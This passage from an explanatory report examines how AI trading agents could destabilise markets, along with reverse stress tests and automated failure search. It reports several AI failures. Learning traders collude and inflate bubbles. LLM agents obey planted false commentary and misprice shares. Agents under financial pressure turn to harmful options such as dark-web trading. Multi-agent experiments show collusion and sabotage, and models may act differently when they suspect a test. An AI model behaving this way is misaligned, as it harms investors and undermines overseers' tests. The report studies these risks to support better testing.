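Goldstein thinks results from such experiments carry over to real markets better than results from experiments on people, because the algorithms cannot distinguish a laboratory from a real market. That is true of algorithms that choose actions from a table of numbers, but not of language models, which often infer that they may be in a test. Even when it is true, the results may not carry over if the simulated market behaves differently from the real one.

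### Planning agents and the investors who follow them

Basic Q-learning traders react to what has just happened. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou 2026), a later paper by the same three economists, describes traders that can plan by anticipating how their trades will affect later prices. The market also contains positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and arbitrageurs, who trade against mispricing, but only up to a limit.

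Suppose good news raises the value of a share from 100 to 110. The planning traders buy until the price reaches 115. The rise attracts the positive-feedback investors, who push the price to 120, and the planning traders sell to them. The price then drops back to 110. Goldstein compares the reversal to a crash.

Coordinating on a bubble is harder than coordinating on cautious trading. Once the bubble is large, each trader does best by selling before the others. A trader who refuses to join at the start is also hard to punish, because there is no bubble yet to exclude it from. The simulated traders overcame both problems without communicating, by reacting to past prices in a more complex way. They converged on these destabilising strategies when positive-feedback trading was strong.

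Economists had already worked out part of this mechanism. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) credits De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann with showing that rational speculators may amplify the trades of positive-feedback investors, and derives a similar result for learning agents on an exchange where a formula sets prices. A well-read tester could therefore have written a scenario about speculators who inflate a bubble. The simulations also show that programs can find the strategy by trial and error, without being told to manipulate anyone.

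These results partly answer the criticism that a test can reveal only what its author put in, because nobody wrote collusion or bubbles into the traders' rules. But the researchers supplied the positive-feedback investors for the planning traders to exploit, and they decided which actions were available. For example, a trader in the collusion study could not have discovered spoofing, because it could choose the size of an order but could not cancel one.

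### Shared views and synchronised selling

If millions of people took financial advice from a few AI models, the obvious worry is that the models would all reach the same opinion. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) tests this concern with a simulation. Each client has an AI agent that forms a view of 20 shares, chooses a portfolio, checks its risk and trades. Price movements combine 33 years of real US share returns with the effect of the agents' own trading. The agents follow rules and are not language models, but Kohli used measurements of real models to set how closely the agents' views agree.

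Those views were very similar. When one company's model served about 80% of clients, as in recent figures for chatbot use, the average correlation between two agents' views, r, was about 0.5. For a large number of agents, the number of independent opinions is roughly 1/r, so millions of clients would have about as much variety of opinion as two independent investors.

Yet these shared views did not cause market-wide selling. An agent that rates one share highly usually buys it with money from selling another, so similar views crowd clients into the same shares without taking much money out of the market. For the whole market to fall, agents must cut their total holdings together, and in the simulation automatic risk rules made them do so. Half of the agents reduced their holdings when volatility rose, and 30% halved them after their client had lost 15%.

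Kohli measured "tail liquidation", the five-day fall caused by the agents' trading that only 1% of five-day periods exceed. It was 1.4% when agents managed 5% of the market. Replacing the dominant provider with ten equal ones made no measurable difference. The agents' tail liquidation was about 1.5 to 1.9 times that of an adviser with the same views that reviewed clients once a month on staggered dates, though these ratios are imprecise.

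Having many model providers protected this market against a common-cause failure at one provider, but not against synchronised selling. When false bad news reached only the dominant provider's agents, the market fell by about 1.05%, compared with 0.19% when it reached only the agents of one of ten equal providers.

A regulator who watched volatility would have missed the danger. Over ten simulated years, annual volatility was 19.5% without agents and 19.7% with agents managing 15% of the market. The difference is small because volatility averages over every day, while the agents sell together only occasionally. For example, a market that rises or falls by 1.2% on each of 250 days has an annual volatility of about 19.0%. If selling by agents deepens one of those falls to 3.2%, annual volatility rises only to about 19.2%.

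Several changes to the agents' behaviour reduced tail liquidation.

| Change | Effect on tail liquidation |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers instead of one dominant one | No measurable effect |
| Spreading each trade over 5 days | −24% |
| Spreading each trade over 10 days | −36% |
| Capping agents' daily trading once it passes a threshold | −35% |
| Giving agents different settings for their risk rules | −52% |
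| Five-day trading, the cap and different settings together | −63% |

Staggered trading alone removed between a quarter and a third of the problem, and the three measures together removed nearly two-thirds, at no measurable cost to clients. The best measure depended on the risk rule. In Kohli's simplified mathematics, slower trading appeared best for rules that respond to volatility, and varied settings for rules that respond to losses. The full simulation showed the opposite, which would have been hard to work out without running it. Most of the volatility that set off sales came from outside events, which slower trading could not change, but slower trading did soften the price falls that triggered more loss-based selling.

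Feedback played a small part in the selling. Even when Kohli gave every agent a risk rule and assumed that prices fell in proportion to sales, his estimate of the strength of feedback, k in the earlier formula, was only 0.06, which enlarges a shock by about 6%. Most of the selling was herding, with agents reacting to the same volatility figures. A predefined scenario applied to all the agents at once could have exposed much of this herding, as with the ten identical programs in the toy market.

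### Possible, but how likely?

When random trading was rare and many investors ignored news, nearly all of Dou and colleagues' simulated markets ended in collusion through reactions to past prices. The chance that two real trading firms would collude this way also depends on whether their market meets those conditions. If a tester puts the chance of that at 10%, and 95% of simulated markets collude under the conditions, the combined figure is 9.5%. The 10% is a guess, and running more simulations does not improve it.

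Kohli's results have the same limitation, because he had to assume what share of the market AI agents would manage. Tail liquidation was 0.6% when he assumed a 1% share and 2.2% when he assumed 15%. Data on such agents' trades do not yet exist at scale. Past crashes are also only a partial guide. When Kohli replayed the 2020 crash with agents managing 10% of the market, the fall was 8.6 percentage points deeper. In a replay of 2008, it was 1.5 points shallower, because the agents sold early and had begun to buy back before the low.

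Regulators can still use these conditions as a checklist. They can ask how many firms cut their holdings in response to the same measure of volatility, whether those firms trade at once or over several days, and how much money is in trend-following strategies. If that amount is small, regulators have less reason to worry about the bubbles that planning agents create.

Comparisons between designs are also more dependable than forecasts of losses. Across 240 simulated economies with randomly chosen settings, most values of tail liquidation lay between 0.3% and 2.8%, a ninefold range. But the three measures combined reduced tail liquidation by 59% to 70% under all 14 alternative assumptions Kohli tried. All 14 versions represented other investors only through a formula for price impact, so none of the results can show whether traders who expected the agents' sales would buy from them or try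 to sell first.

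## Experiments with markets of language-model agents

Kohli's simulated advisers had opinions as similar as those of real AI models, but they traded by fixed rules. Other researchers have let the models themselves trade. In each round, a language-model agent (a large language model with a goal, some information and the ability to act) reads a description of the market and replies with an order.

The results of these experiments seem to conflict. In one experiment, agents that all read the same false commentary drove prices far from fair value. In another, agents copied one another less than finance professionals did. Much of the difference probably comes from what the researchers let the agents see.

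### Errors that a larger crowd does not remove

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) splits each agent's order into two parts. One part corrects the price. If a share is worth $120 and costs $100, the agent buys in proportion to the $20 gap. The other part, called an error here for short, is everything else, such as a response to the recent trend or to the tone of the news, and some of it may be sensible. Unrelated errors mostly cancel out because some agents buy too much while others buy too little, but errors that agents share do not cancel.

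Suppose there are N agents. The variance of each agent's error, which measures how large it tends to be, is s, and the correlation between any two agents' errors is r. When the errors are added up, each agent contributes s, and each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs contributes rs. The price responds to the average order, so the total is divided by N²:

variance of the average error = [Ns + N(N − 1)rs] / N² = (1 − r)s/N + rs.

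The first term shrinks as more agents join, but the second stays the same. The table shows the result when s is 0.02.

| Number of agents | Variance if errors are unrelated (r = 0) | Variance if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 |
| 1,000 | 0.00002 | 0.01001 |

The typical size of an error is the square root of its variance, so with r at 0.5, the average error of 1,000 agents is still about 71% as large as one agent's error, compared with about 3% if the errors were unrelated. Kohli's estimate that millions of clients would have about as much variety of opinion as two investors follows from the same formula. Ross and colleagues measured values close to those in the table, with a variance of 0.021 for one model and a floor of 0.010.

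The floor is r multiplied by s, so it can fall even when models agree more. If better models raised r from 0.3 to 0.5 but cut s from 0.04 to 0.02, the floor would fall from 0.012 to 0.010. Ross and colleagues acknowledge this, but their results show only how r changes as models improve.

### Do better models make more similar errors?

To measure r, the researchers gave seven models the same 64 descriptions of a market, which varied in the gap between price and fair value, the recent trend, the volatility and the views of analysts. They averaged each model's five answers to each description, removed the part that the price gap explained, and compared what was left.

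Among the 21 pairs formed by the seven models, pairs of more capable models, as measured by general tests unrelated to trading, made more similar errors. Capability and whether the two models came from the same company together accounted for 48% or 58% of the differences between pairs in error similarity, depending on the test. Coming from the same company made no clear difference by itself. If that holds more widely, regulators cannot count on firms to behave differently just because they buy their models from different companies. Kohli reached a similar conclusion about market-wide selling, but there the cause was shared risk rules.

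The evidence is suggestive but limited. The 21 pairs are not independent observations, because each model appears in six of them. The paper's appendix lists two models from each of four companies, so only three or four pairs can have shared a provider. Averaging five answers also removes some of the randomness that would make real orders differ. The leftover part includes any response to the analysts' views, so better models may agree partly because they interpret those views correctly.

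### The same agents with true and false information

Ross and colleagues then let agents trade a single share for 100 rounds. Its fair value started at $100, jumped to $120 after a third of the rounds and fell to $90 after two-thirds. The agents saw the price, its recent history, their own holdings and a slightly noisy estimate of fair value. They traded alongside simulated "noise traders", who bought and sold at random.

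When the information was accurate, prices stayed closer to fair value as agents replaced noise traders, whichever of the three models was tested. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which traded most aggressively on a given price gap, left an average pricing error of about $1.33. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most cautious, left about $2.10. Acting alike was useful here because all the agents pushed the price in the right direction.

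In the damaging version, every agent read eight pieces of commentary each round, all claiming that the displayed estimate was 25–30% too high. The commentary also told agents to trade on a lower figure. An agent that believed it would have valued a share worth $120 at only $92 to $96, so at a price of $100 it would have sold when it should have bought.

The pricing error grew with the agents' share of the market. When agents did all the trading, it was five to seven times as large as in a market of noise traders alone. With the false commentary, only 68% of the Gemini agents' orders, 54% of Claude Haiku 4.5's and 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's pushed the price towards fair value. When the researchers replaced it with generic remarks that pointed in no consistent direction, the figure was 100% for all three models.

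The most capable of the three models did worst, possibly because it was better at following instructions, including the harmful ones in the commentary. But three models are too few to establish a trend.

The experiment shows how much damage a shared false belief could do, but not how likely such a belief is, because the researchers wrote the commentary and made it unanimous. False stories in the real world are usually less convincing. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a program wrote fake financial news and refined it according to a trading agent's reactions. About 69% of the fake items reached the agent's decision, but only 27% changed its trade. If a story misled only a quarter of the agents in a market, the others could trade against the error and limit it.

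A tester could also have found much of this danger without a market, by giving one agent the false commentary and a price of $100 and seeing whether it sold. The agents went wrong together because they shared an input, so in that respect the result looks more like a common-cause failure than an interaction failure. The simulated market added an estimate of how far the price would move.

The size of the effect is also uncertain because Ross and colleagues ran each condition only five times with accurate information and three times with false commentary. That may be enough to detect a fivefold difference in the average, but it is too few to learn much about rare crashes. Even five runs without a crash would be compatible with a crash rate of up to 45%. Ren and colleagues add that trading agents do not reliably repeat a decision when given identical inputs, which is another reason to run more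 trials.

Each simulated market also contained agents of only one model, so the experiment did not show what happens when different models trade together. It did not vary the number of agents either, so the market simulations did not test the formula's main prediction. Because all the agents started with the same portfolio, they ran out of cash or shares at about the same time. Ross and colleagues identify this as the main reason agents in their market shared errors even when they ran on different models. Real funds hold different portfolios, which should weaken that effect.

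### A study in which agents herded less than people

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2026) examines whether AI agents ignore what they know in order to follow the crowd. Hansen and Lee, two economists in the US Federal Reserve system, repeated a 2009 experiment in which 32 finance professionals in London played a trading game, but used 32 AI agents instead. They ran the game separately with four models and averaged the results.

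In the game, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, and its price starts at 50. Each trader sees the earlier trades and receives a private signal, white for good news or blue for bad, which is right 70% of the time. The traders say whether they would buy, sell or do nothing after each signal, and then one of them trades. A simulated market maker adjusts the price before the next turn.

In one of the game's two main versions, the market maker knows that every trader has information, so the price fully reflects earlier trades and a trader does best by following the signal. The AI agents bought on good signals and sold on bad ones in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals.

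In the other version, the market maker assumes there is only a 15% chance that traders have any information. The price therefore moves too slowly, and following the crowd, or herding, can be profitable. The AI agents followed their signals in 97% of decisions, compared with 51% for the professionals. The agents never herded, although herding would have been profitable in 37% of their decisions.

In one example, a Claude 3.7 agent ignored the earlier trades and chose to sell when it should have bought. The first six turns had produced four purchases, one sale and one turn with no trade, and the price had reached 62. Those trades suggested three more good signals than bad ones. The agent then received a bad signal, which reduced the difference to two. Each extra good signal multiplies the odds that the asset is worth 100 by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, so the odds were about 5.4 to 1 and the asset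 was worth about 84. (Hansen and Lee's figure is 83 because they allow for a few random trades.) The agent used only its own signal and calculated that the asset was worth 30.

This mistake makes the agents worse traders but may make the market more stable, because agents with different signals keep trading in different directions. Firms would try to correct it. When Hansen and Lee told the agents whenever herding would be profitable, they herded in 47% of decisions and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to about 15 units of the game's currency.

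The economists then simulated 100 turns of trading at the rates they had observed. In most runs, prices reached the right value faster when agents had the extra advice. In a few runs, an early wrong signal set off a cascade, and the price stayed wrong. After 100 turns, three-quarters of the runs had a pricing error of 0.13 or less, but the worst had an error of 99.99. A regulator who looked only at the typical run would conclude that the advice had made the market safer.

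The agents also had a weakness that appeared only when the economists changed the colours. With green for good news and red for bad, they followed their signals almost every time. With the colours reversed, they did so in only 51% of decisions, and in a quarter they did the exact opposite of what the signal implied. All of these reversed decisions came from Claude 3.5, which got every decision backwards. The newer Claude 3.7 behaved much the same with either set of colours. If most firms used a model with such a weakness, an unusual way of presenting news could make them all wrong at once. Someone testing a single agent could find this, but only by thinking to reverse the colours.

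The study is good evidence that these models did not simply copy other traders in this game. It is much weaker evidence about crashes, because only one agent traded at a time, no agent had borrowed money, and falling prices could not force any of them to sell. Each agent also received its own signal, so the group had more varied information than agents reading the same news might have.

### When others' choices are the only guide

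A study in *Science Advances* reached a very different result with some of the same models. Öz (2026) reports in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that Giordano De Marzo and colleagues created groups of agents from ten models and gave each agent one of two meaningless options. One at a time, agents saw what all the others had chosen and then chose again. They had no memory of earlier rounds, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to follow the majority.

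Most models still tended to choose the more popular option, and small majorities could grow until the whole group agreed. If 52 out of 100 agents hold option A, for example, the majority tends to grow when the next agent has a 55% probability of choosing A, but tends to shrink when that probability is 51%. The researchers found that one number, the "majority force", captured how strongly each model followed the crowd, and the same mathematics describes how atoms line up in a magnet.

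Groups above a certain size were very unlikely to agree, and this limit was generally higher for more capable models. It was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, about 80 for GPT-4o and around 1,000 or perhaps more for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached agreement with 1,000 agents, the largest group tested.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B also took part in Hansen and Lee's game, and neither herded with the original colours. This is most likely because the trading game gave them a private signal, while in De Marzo's experiment they saw only what others had chosen. A model that herds in one situation may not herd in another, so a single kind of test is not enough to certify a model as "non-herding".

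De Marzo told Öz that agents that are well behaved individually could settle into a harmful collective state just by conforming. His experiment did not test this, since neither option was better than the other, but it suggests an easy way to look for the danger. A tester could show one agent many different splits of opinion, record how often it joins the majority, and use the results to estimate what a large group would do. This resembles testing each program in the toy market at every price. The method would work less well for agents that remember past rounds or argue with one another.

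### How the designs explain the disagreement

Hansen and Lee looked for herding caused by agents copying one another and found little. The agents in Ross and colleagues' market did not need to copy one another because they all read the same text. In both studies, the agents may have relied on the most direct information available to them.

| Experiment | Main information each agent had | Could agents see others' choices? | Result |
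|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues, accurate information | An estimate of fair value | Only through the price | Prices closer to fair value |
| Ross and colleagues, false commentary | The same false claims | Only through the price | Large pricing errors |
| Hansen and Lee, slow-moving price | Its own signal | Yes | No herding |
| Hansen and Lee, with advice | Its own signal, and when herding would pay | Yes | Herding in 47% of decisions |
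| De Marzo's two options | Nothing except others' choices | Yes | Most models tended to follow the majority |

Results also depend on how easily agents can work out an asset's value. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) used a type of experiment in which people often create bubbles, but the models usually kept prices near fair value. Hansen and Lee point out that the agents had full information about expected dividends and interest rates, which made fair value easy to calculate. The agents also finished with more similar portfolio values than people did, which suggests that they used a narrower range of strategies. This becomes a problem when the common strategy is wrong, because fewer traders take the other side.

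TwinMarket, a simulated stock market with a news system and a social network, gave agents more ways to influence one another. According to *Integrating Large Language Models in Financial Investments and Market Analysis* (2025), it produced booms and busts, self-fulfilling prophecies and crashes triggered by information. Rumours and trusted voices could shift sentiment across the whole market. This fits the idea that agents herd more when they talk to one another and the right price is less obvious. TwinMarket also reproduced some statistical patterns of real prices, but this is weak evidence that its agents behave like real investors, because the zero-intelligence traders in the model of the 2010 crash also reproduced some of these patterns.

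Alejandro Lopez-Lira built another simulated stock market with language models. He argues that researchers can use it for counterfactual experiments, as Hansen and Lee note. These experiments change one feature of the market, such as who sees the news first, and keep the rest the same. This is a better way to explain conflicting results than comparing studies that differ in models, instructions and trading rules.

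The wording of instructions may also matter. Hansen and Lee's results barely changed when they varied the randomness of a model's answers. However, they cite a 2025 study by Muntoni in which agents kept prices steadier and closer to fair value than people did, but only under some settings and instructions. Agents might also behave differently when a scenario looks like a test. None of these experiments shows that their agents behave like the ones firms use.

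### Trading books, choosing restaurants and running firms

Some experiments outside finance have a clearer measure of what the agents should have achieved. For Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away. They told a Claude agent what they liked to read, and it then traded with other employees' agents. The employees also ranked ten books so that the researchers could check how well the agents had learned their tastes. After a chat of about five minutes, an agent put a pair of books in the same order as its owner 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

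Anthropic concluded that the agents traded well but the market fell short, mainly because the agents knew too little about their owners. If so, better negotiators would not have fixed the main problem. Researchers then reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did. If the same is true in finance, firms that give one model different instructions may get less varied behavior than they expect.

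Microsoft simulated a market in which 100 customer agents chose among 300 restaurant agents. With perfect search, models such as GPT-5 could get customers close to the best possible result. But when the search tool returned up to 100 options instead of three, most models made worse choices. With Claude Sonnet 4, customers' welfare fell from 1,800 to 600 on Microsoft's scale. A designer might reasonably have expected more choice to help. A test of one customer agent could reveal this weakness if it used a realistically long list.

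*Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) describes something closer to an interaction failure. Agents ran small businesses in a simulated economy, where ordinary coordination failures caused losses and many of the businesses went bankrupt. The researchers also found that financial pressure could change which tools an agent chose, and that the available ways out of trouble were often harmful, such as trading on the dark web. An agent tested at a profitable firm might never show this behaviour. A predefined scenario could put a single agent in a firm that was already losing money, but the tester would first have to suspect that interactions between agents might cause such losses.

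Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments with groups of Claude agents. The company argues that habits that seem harmless in one agent can together make the whole system fail. Like the simulations of learning traders, these experiments show which failures are possible but not how often they would occur in a real market.

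### Project Logos

The Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, have begun to build their own simulated market for *Project Logos* (BIS, 2026). The project is probably part of the work with foreign counterparts that Breeden described in her April letter. Researchers will compare portfolio managers that follow fixed rules with managers that run on language models. They will study how the language-model managers interpret information, divide money among assets and respond to limits, and what makes their decisions more or less alike.

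The comparison could help locate the source of a problem. Suppose both kinds of manager start with the same portfolios and receive the same bad news. If only the language-model managers sell together, the likely cause is how they interpret the news. If both kinds sell, the cause is more likely to be something they share, such as a limit on losses. In the first case, a regulator might ask firms to use more varied models. In the second, it might ask them to vary their limits.

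According to a BIS project poster, the researchers also plan to examine amplification under stress and explore ways of changing the agents' behaviour. The planned outputs are a working prototype and a report. BIS listed the project as ongoing in June 2026 and gave no results.

The most useful design would separately vary whether managers receive the same news and whether they can see one another's trades. Researchers could run each of the four combinations with rule-based managers, then with copies of one language model, then with a mixture of models. This would show whether agents act alike because they read the same information or because they copy one another, which the existing studies cannot settle even taken together. The design would still leave out much of what happens in a flash crash, because it would cover portfolio managers but not high-frequency traders.

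## Working backwards from failure: reverse stress tests and automated search

In the experiments with AI agents, researchers set the starting conditions and watch what happens. Testers can also work backwards in a reverse stress test, starting with a failure, such as a bank without enough capital or a market without buyers, and looking for the circumstances that would cause it. Supervisors ask banks to run these tests on their own businesses. Engineers have automated the search with algorithms that can try thousands of sequences of events nobody specified in advance.

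### Asking a bank what would sink it

In a reverse stress test, a firm describes what would cause its business to fail or some other loss chosen in advance. Individual firms in the UK and the EU have to do this (Grigat and Caccioli, 2017, *Reverse stress testing interbank networks*). A reverse test is harder to game than a published scenario. A bank might swap mortgages for long-term bonds to do well in a test of falling house prices, but an honest reverse test would then show that a rise in interest rates could cause the loss.

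According to ECB Banking Supervision's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026), 110 of the euro area's largest banks took a reverse stress test that year. Each bank had to design a geopolitical scenario that would lower its main capital ratio by at least three percentage points. This is a heavy loss but not a failure; in years when European banking sectors lost capital, the median fall was about 2.25 to 2.5 points.

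The size of the shock required to reach the target varied widely between banks. If a bank reaches it only in an implausibly harsh scenario, the bank may be safe or its model may respond too weakly to adverse conditions, and the test result alone does not show which.

The banks also listed what they would do to limit the damage. About 40% planned to sell loans or other assets, 50% to reduce or stop new business, and 22% to raise capital, for example by issuing shares. Most of these plans looked reasonable individually, but ECB Banking Supervision warned that they might work less well if many banks tried them at once. Suppose the 44 banks planning sales each want to sell €2 billion of loans, and buyers have €30 billion to spend. The banks would then be unable to sell most of the €88 billion of loans at close to the planned price.

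The supervisors saw this problem only by comparing the banks' answers. To learn what the banks would do when their sales failed, the supervisors would have to send the combined plans back for another round, as the Bank of England did in its system-wide exercise.

### The most plausible route to a given loss

A computer can run a reverse stress test if the tester specifies how losses depend on shocks and how likely the shocks are. Suppose a bank's loss is 3x + 4y, where x is a fall in house prices and y is a rise in interest rates, both measured in standard deviations (the typical size of a move). The two shocks are unrelated, and each follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average of zero. The bank fails if it loses 10 or more.

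A tester might write one scenario in which house prices fall by 2 and another in which interest rates rise by 2. The bank would lose 6 in the first and 8 in the second, and would pass both. The bank would fail from one shock alone only if house prices fell by at least 3.33 or interest rates rose by at least 2.5.

A combination can do it with smaller moves. The likelihood of any pair of shocks is proportional to exp(−(x² + y²)/2), so the most plausible failure is the pair with the smallest x² + y² that still produces a loss of 10. On a graph, this is the point on the line 3x + 4y = 10 that is closest to zero. The shortest route to a line meets it at a right angle, which here means that x and y must be in the ratio 3 to 4:

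x = 10 × 3/25 = 1.2 and y = 10 × 4/25 = 1.6.

The distance from zero is √(1.2² + 1.6²) = 2. This combination is about 35 times as likely as the fall in house prices that would sink the bank on its own, and about three times as likely as the rise in interest rates that would do so.

Suppose forced selling enlarges every loss by a quarter (k = 0.2 in the earlier feedback formula). An initial loss of 8 is then enough to cause failure, and the nearest failure moves to x = 0.96 and y = 1.28, at a distance of 1.6. The table shows how this distance shrinks as feedback gets stronger.

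| Feedback multiplies losses by | Distance to the nearest failure | Chance of losing 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no feedback) | 2.0 | 2.3% |
| 1.25 | 1.6 | 5.5% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 16% |
| 5 | 0.4 | 34% |

A model without feedback makes failure look too remote. It can also point to the wrong scenario if feedback enlarges some losses more than others. For example, if falling bond prices force other banks to sell bonds, the losses from interest rates might double, making total losses 3x + 8y. The nearest failure is then at about x = 0.4 and y = 1.1. The bank's main danger is now a moderate rise in interest rates, with a small contribution from house prices.

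The difference is even larger in the toy market of ten programs. The smallest shock that brings the price down to 88 is 2 when the test includes the programs' reactions and 12 when it leaves them out.

### Searching within a limit of plausibility

Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009) take the opposite approach in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, setting a limit on how implausible a scenario may be and searching for the largest loss within it. In the example without feedback, the largest loss within a distance of 2 is 10, so both searches find the same scenario.

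They argue that a tester who picks scenarios by hand may overlook a plausible disaster, which creates "an illusion of safety", or may report an alarming loss from a scenario so unlikely that managers don't know whether to act on it. A search limited to plausible scenarios avoids both errors if the model of losses is right.

Real shocks are often related, so they use a measure called the Mahalanobis distance. For a scenario r, with average values μ and a matrix C that records how the shocks vary together, the distance is

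√[(r − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (r − μ)].

Suppose two countries' house prices have a correlation of 0.8. A fall of two standard deviations in both has a distance of 2.1. If prices fall by two standard deviations in one country and rise by two in the other, the distance is 6.3, because the two markets rarely move in opposite directions.

The measure also helps a tester who wants to fix only one variable. Breuer and colleagues show that the scenario is most plausible when the other variables take the values expected given the fixed one. If prices in the first country fall by 2, the tester should assume a fall of 1.6 in the second. Leaving the second country at its average makes the scenario less plausible, raising the distance from 2 to 3.3.

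They also compare the loss in the worst scenario with the losses from each of its shocks alone, which can reveal shocks whose combined loss exceeds the sum of their separate losses. Suppose a bank has lent Swiss francs to borrowers who earn euros. A recession alone costs it 2, a rise in the franc alone costs it 3, and both together cost it 10. A tester who studied one risk at a time and added up the losses would get 5, and so miss half of the total. The interaction here is between shocks rather than institutions, but the same comparison would work for both.

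The weak point is the matrix C, which testers estimate from past data. If they measure a correlation of 0.1 in calm years, a joint fall of 2 in both countries has a distance of 2.7. If the correlation jumps to 0.8 in a crisis, as happened with American mortgage defaults before 2008, the true distance is 2.1. A search with a limit of 2.5 that used the calm-year estimate would wrongly exclude the joint fall.

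*Systematic and Systemic Stress Tests* (Summer and Breuer, 2019) deals with part of this problem by letting the probabilities change, within a limit on how far they may depart from those in past data. It also combines the search with Cont and Schaanning's fire-sale model and illustrates this with 51 European banks and falling house prices in Italy and Spain. Breuer, Summer and Branko Urošević argue in a related working paper that European tests show some fragile banks as resilient, according to Central Banking's *Ignoring fire sales weakens stress tests*.

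### Running contagion backwards

Grigat and Caccioli reversed a version of DebtRank, the network model in which lenders mark down their loans as a borrower loses equity. Using 2015 data on 44 large European banks, they set a target, such as every bank losing at least 10% of its equity, and calculated the smallest outside shocks that would reach it within a given number of rounds.

The answer depends heavily on λ, which measures how strongly distress grows or fades as it passes through the network. It plays much the same role as k. Suppose all the banks are identical and take one outside loss at the start, which they do not recover. The outside loss needed for a total loss of 10% after ten rounds is:

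| λ | Outside loss needed, as a share of equity |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% |
| 1 | 1% |
| 1.5 | 0.09% |

Describing a scenario is of little use in the last case, because an ordinary bad day could cause the loss. The supervisor has learned that the network itself is unstable and needs more capital or less lending between banks.

In the model of European banks, the necessary shocks also fell on fewer banks as λ rose. Grigat and Caccioli used this to decide where extra capital would help most. They added 5% to the banks' total capital, either in proportion to what each bank already had or in proportion to its share of the shock. The two methods worked about equally well when λ was below 1, but allocating capital by share of the shock worked significantly better when λ was above 1. The ranking of banks was also fairly stable. Randomly changing each bank's equity by up to 10% moved a bank by less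 than one place on average.

However, they measured the benefit against the same scenario they had used to decide where to put the capital. A second search might have found a new weak point among the banks that received little capital. The model also assumes that every bank lends to every other and that banks do nothing as losses spread, so it cannot find a failure that begins with a bank's decision to sell.

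Another approach is to simulate many futures and keep the bad ones. In *Stress testing with multiple scenarios*, Aikman, Angotti and Budnik (2024) simulated about 90 euro-area banks and selected the futures in which the banks' combined capital ratio fell from 15.2% to below 10%. In their model, weak banks cut lending, which weakens the economy and hurts the banks again.

| Time allowed | Chance of a ratio below 10% | Typical route |
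|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.2% | Inflation jumps and interest rates rise sharply |
| Three years | 2.8% | A deep recession with large falls in asset prices |
| Five years | 9% | A shallower recession that lasts longer |

The one-year route resembles the rise in rates that hurt Silicon Valley Bank. This is weak evidence of foresight, because the simulations start at the end of 2022, after inflation had taken off. But the simulations do show that one scenario a year is too few, because how banks are most likely to fail depends on how long the trouble lasts.

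In their simulations, Aikman and colleagues also found a point beyond which slightly worse economic conditions did much more damage to the banks. After three years, the capital ratio was below 12.7% in the worst tenth of futures, below 11.8% in the worst twentieth, and below 7.2% in the worst hundredth.

They then searched for feedback directly, by selecting the futures in which the banks' own cuts in lending did the most harm. These were fairly similar to the futures they had found by looking for low capital and weak lending. So in that model, a tester who ignored feedback when choosing scenarios would still have found similar ones, as long as the model itself included feedback.

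### Teaching an algorithm to cause near-collisions

Some failures depend on a precise series of events, and there may be too many possible series to sample at random. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) describe an algorithm that learns to find these failures. They used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They searched for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

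The search works as follows:

1. The simulator puts two or three aircraft on courses that are likely to bring them close together.
2. At each step, the algorithm chooses a disturbance. In these tests, the disturbances were the pilots' own manoeuvres, such as a turn or a change in the rate of climb.
3. The simulator works out what each aircraft's sensors detect, what ACAS X advises and how the pilots respond, then moves the aircraft.
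4. The algorithm receives a higher score for a more probable disturbance. At the end, it receives a bonus if there was a near-collision, or a penalty equal to the closest distance if there was not.
5. The aircraft return to their starting positions and the algorithm tries again. It favours choices that have scored well but also keeps trying neglected ones.

The total score for a sequence is

sum of log(probability of each disturbance) + bonus for a near-collision, or − closest distance if there was none.

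The penalty guides the algorithm towards failures. The logarithms make it prefer likely ones, because the sequence with the highest sum of log probabilities also has the highest product of probabilities. Suppose one failure requires ten disturbances that each have a probability of 50%, and another requires nine with a probability of 90% and one with a probability of 1%. The first sequence has a probability of about 0.1% and the second about 0.4%. The algorithm would choose the second, although a person might dismiss it because it includes one very unlikely event.

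Without this part of the score, the search would return many useless failures. A car can always swerve into another's path at the last moment, and no safety system could prevent every such crash.

The researchers received ACAS X as a finished program and could not see its internal state, so they had the algorithm choose the numbers that start the simulator's random-number generators. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that this avoids having to control every part of a complicated simulator explicitly. The same method could test trading systems whose owners refuse to reveal their code but let testers run them.

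### What the search found in ACAS X

The algorithm found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 encounters between three. These figures greatly exceed the real risk, because the aircraft started on dangerous courses and the algorithm then chose the worst manoeuvres it could find. In a separate set of almost six million simulated encounters with ACAS X, about one in 5,700 ended in a near-collision.

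Lee and colleagues sorted the failures by hand. Most had several causes, but some patterns recurred.

| What happened | Why the advice failed |
|---|---|
| The aircraft crossed in altitude before a pilot reacted | The pilot began to climb from below the other aircraft |
| One aircraft turned fast while the other descended fast | The time left to avoid a collision shrank too quickly |
| A pilot first moved against the advice | The aircraft got closer before the pilot complied |
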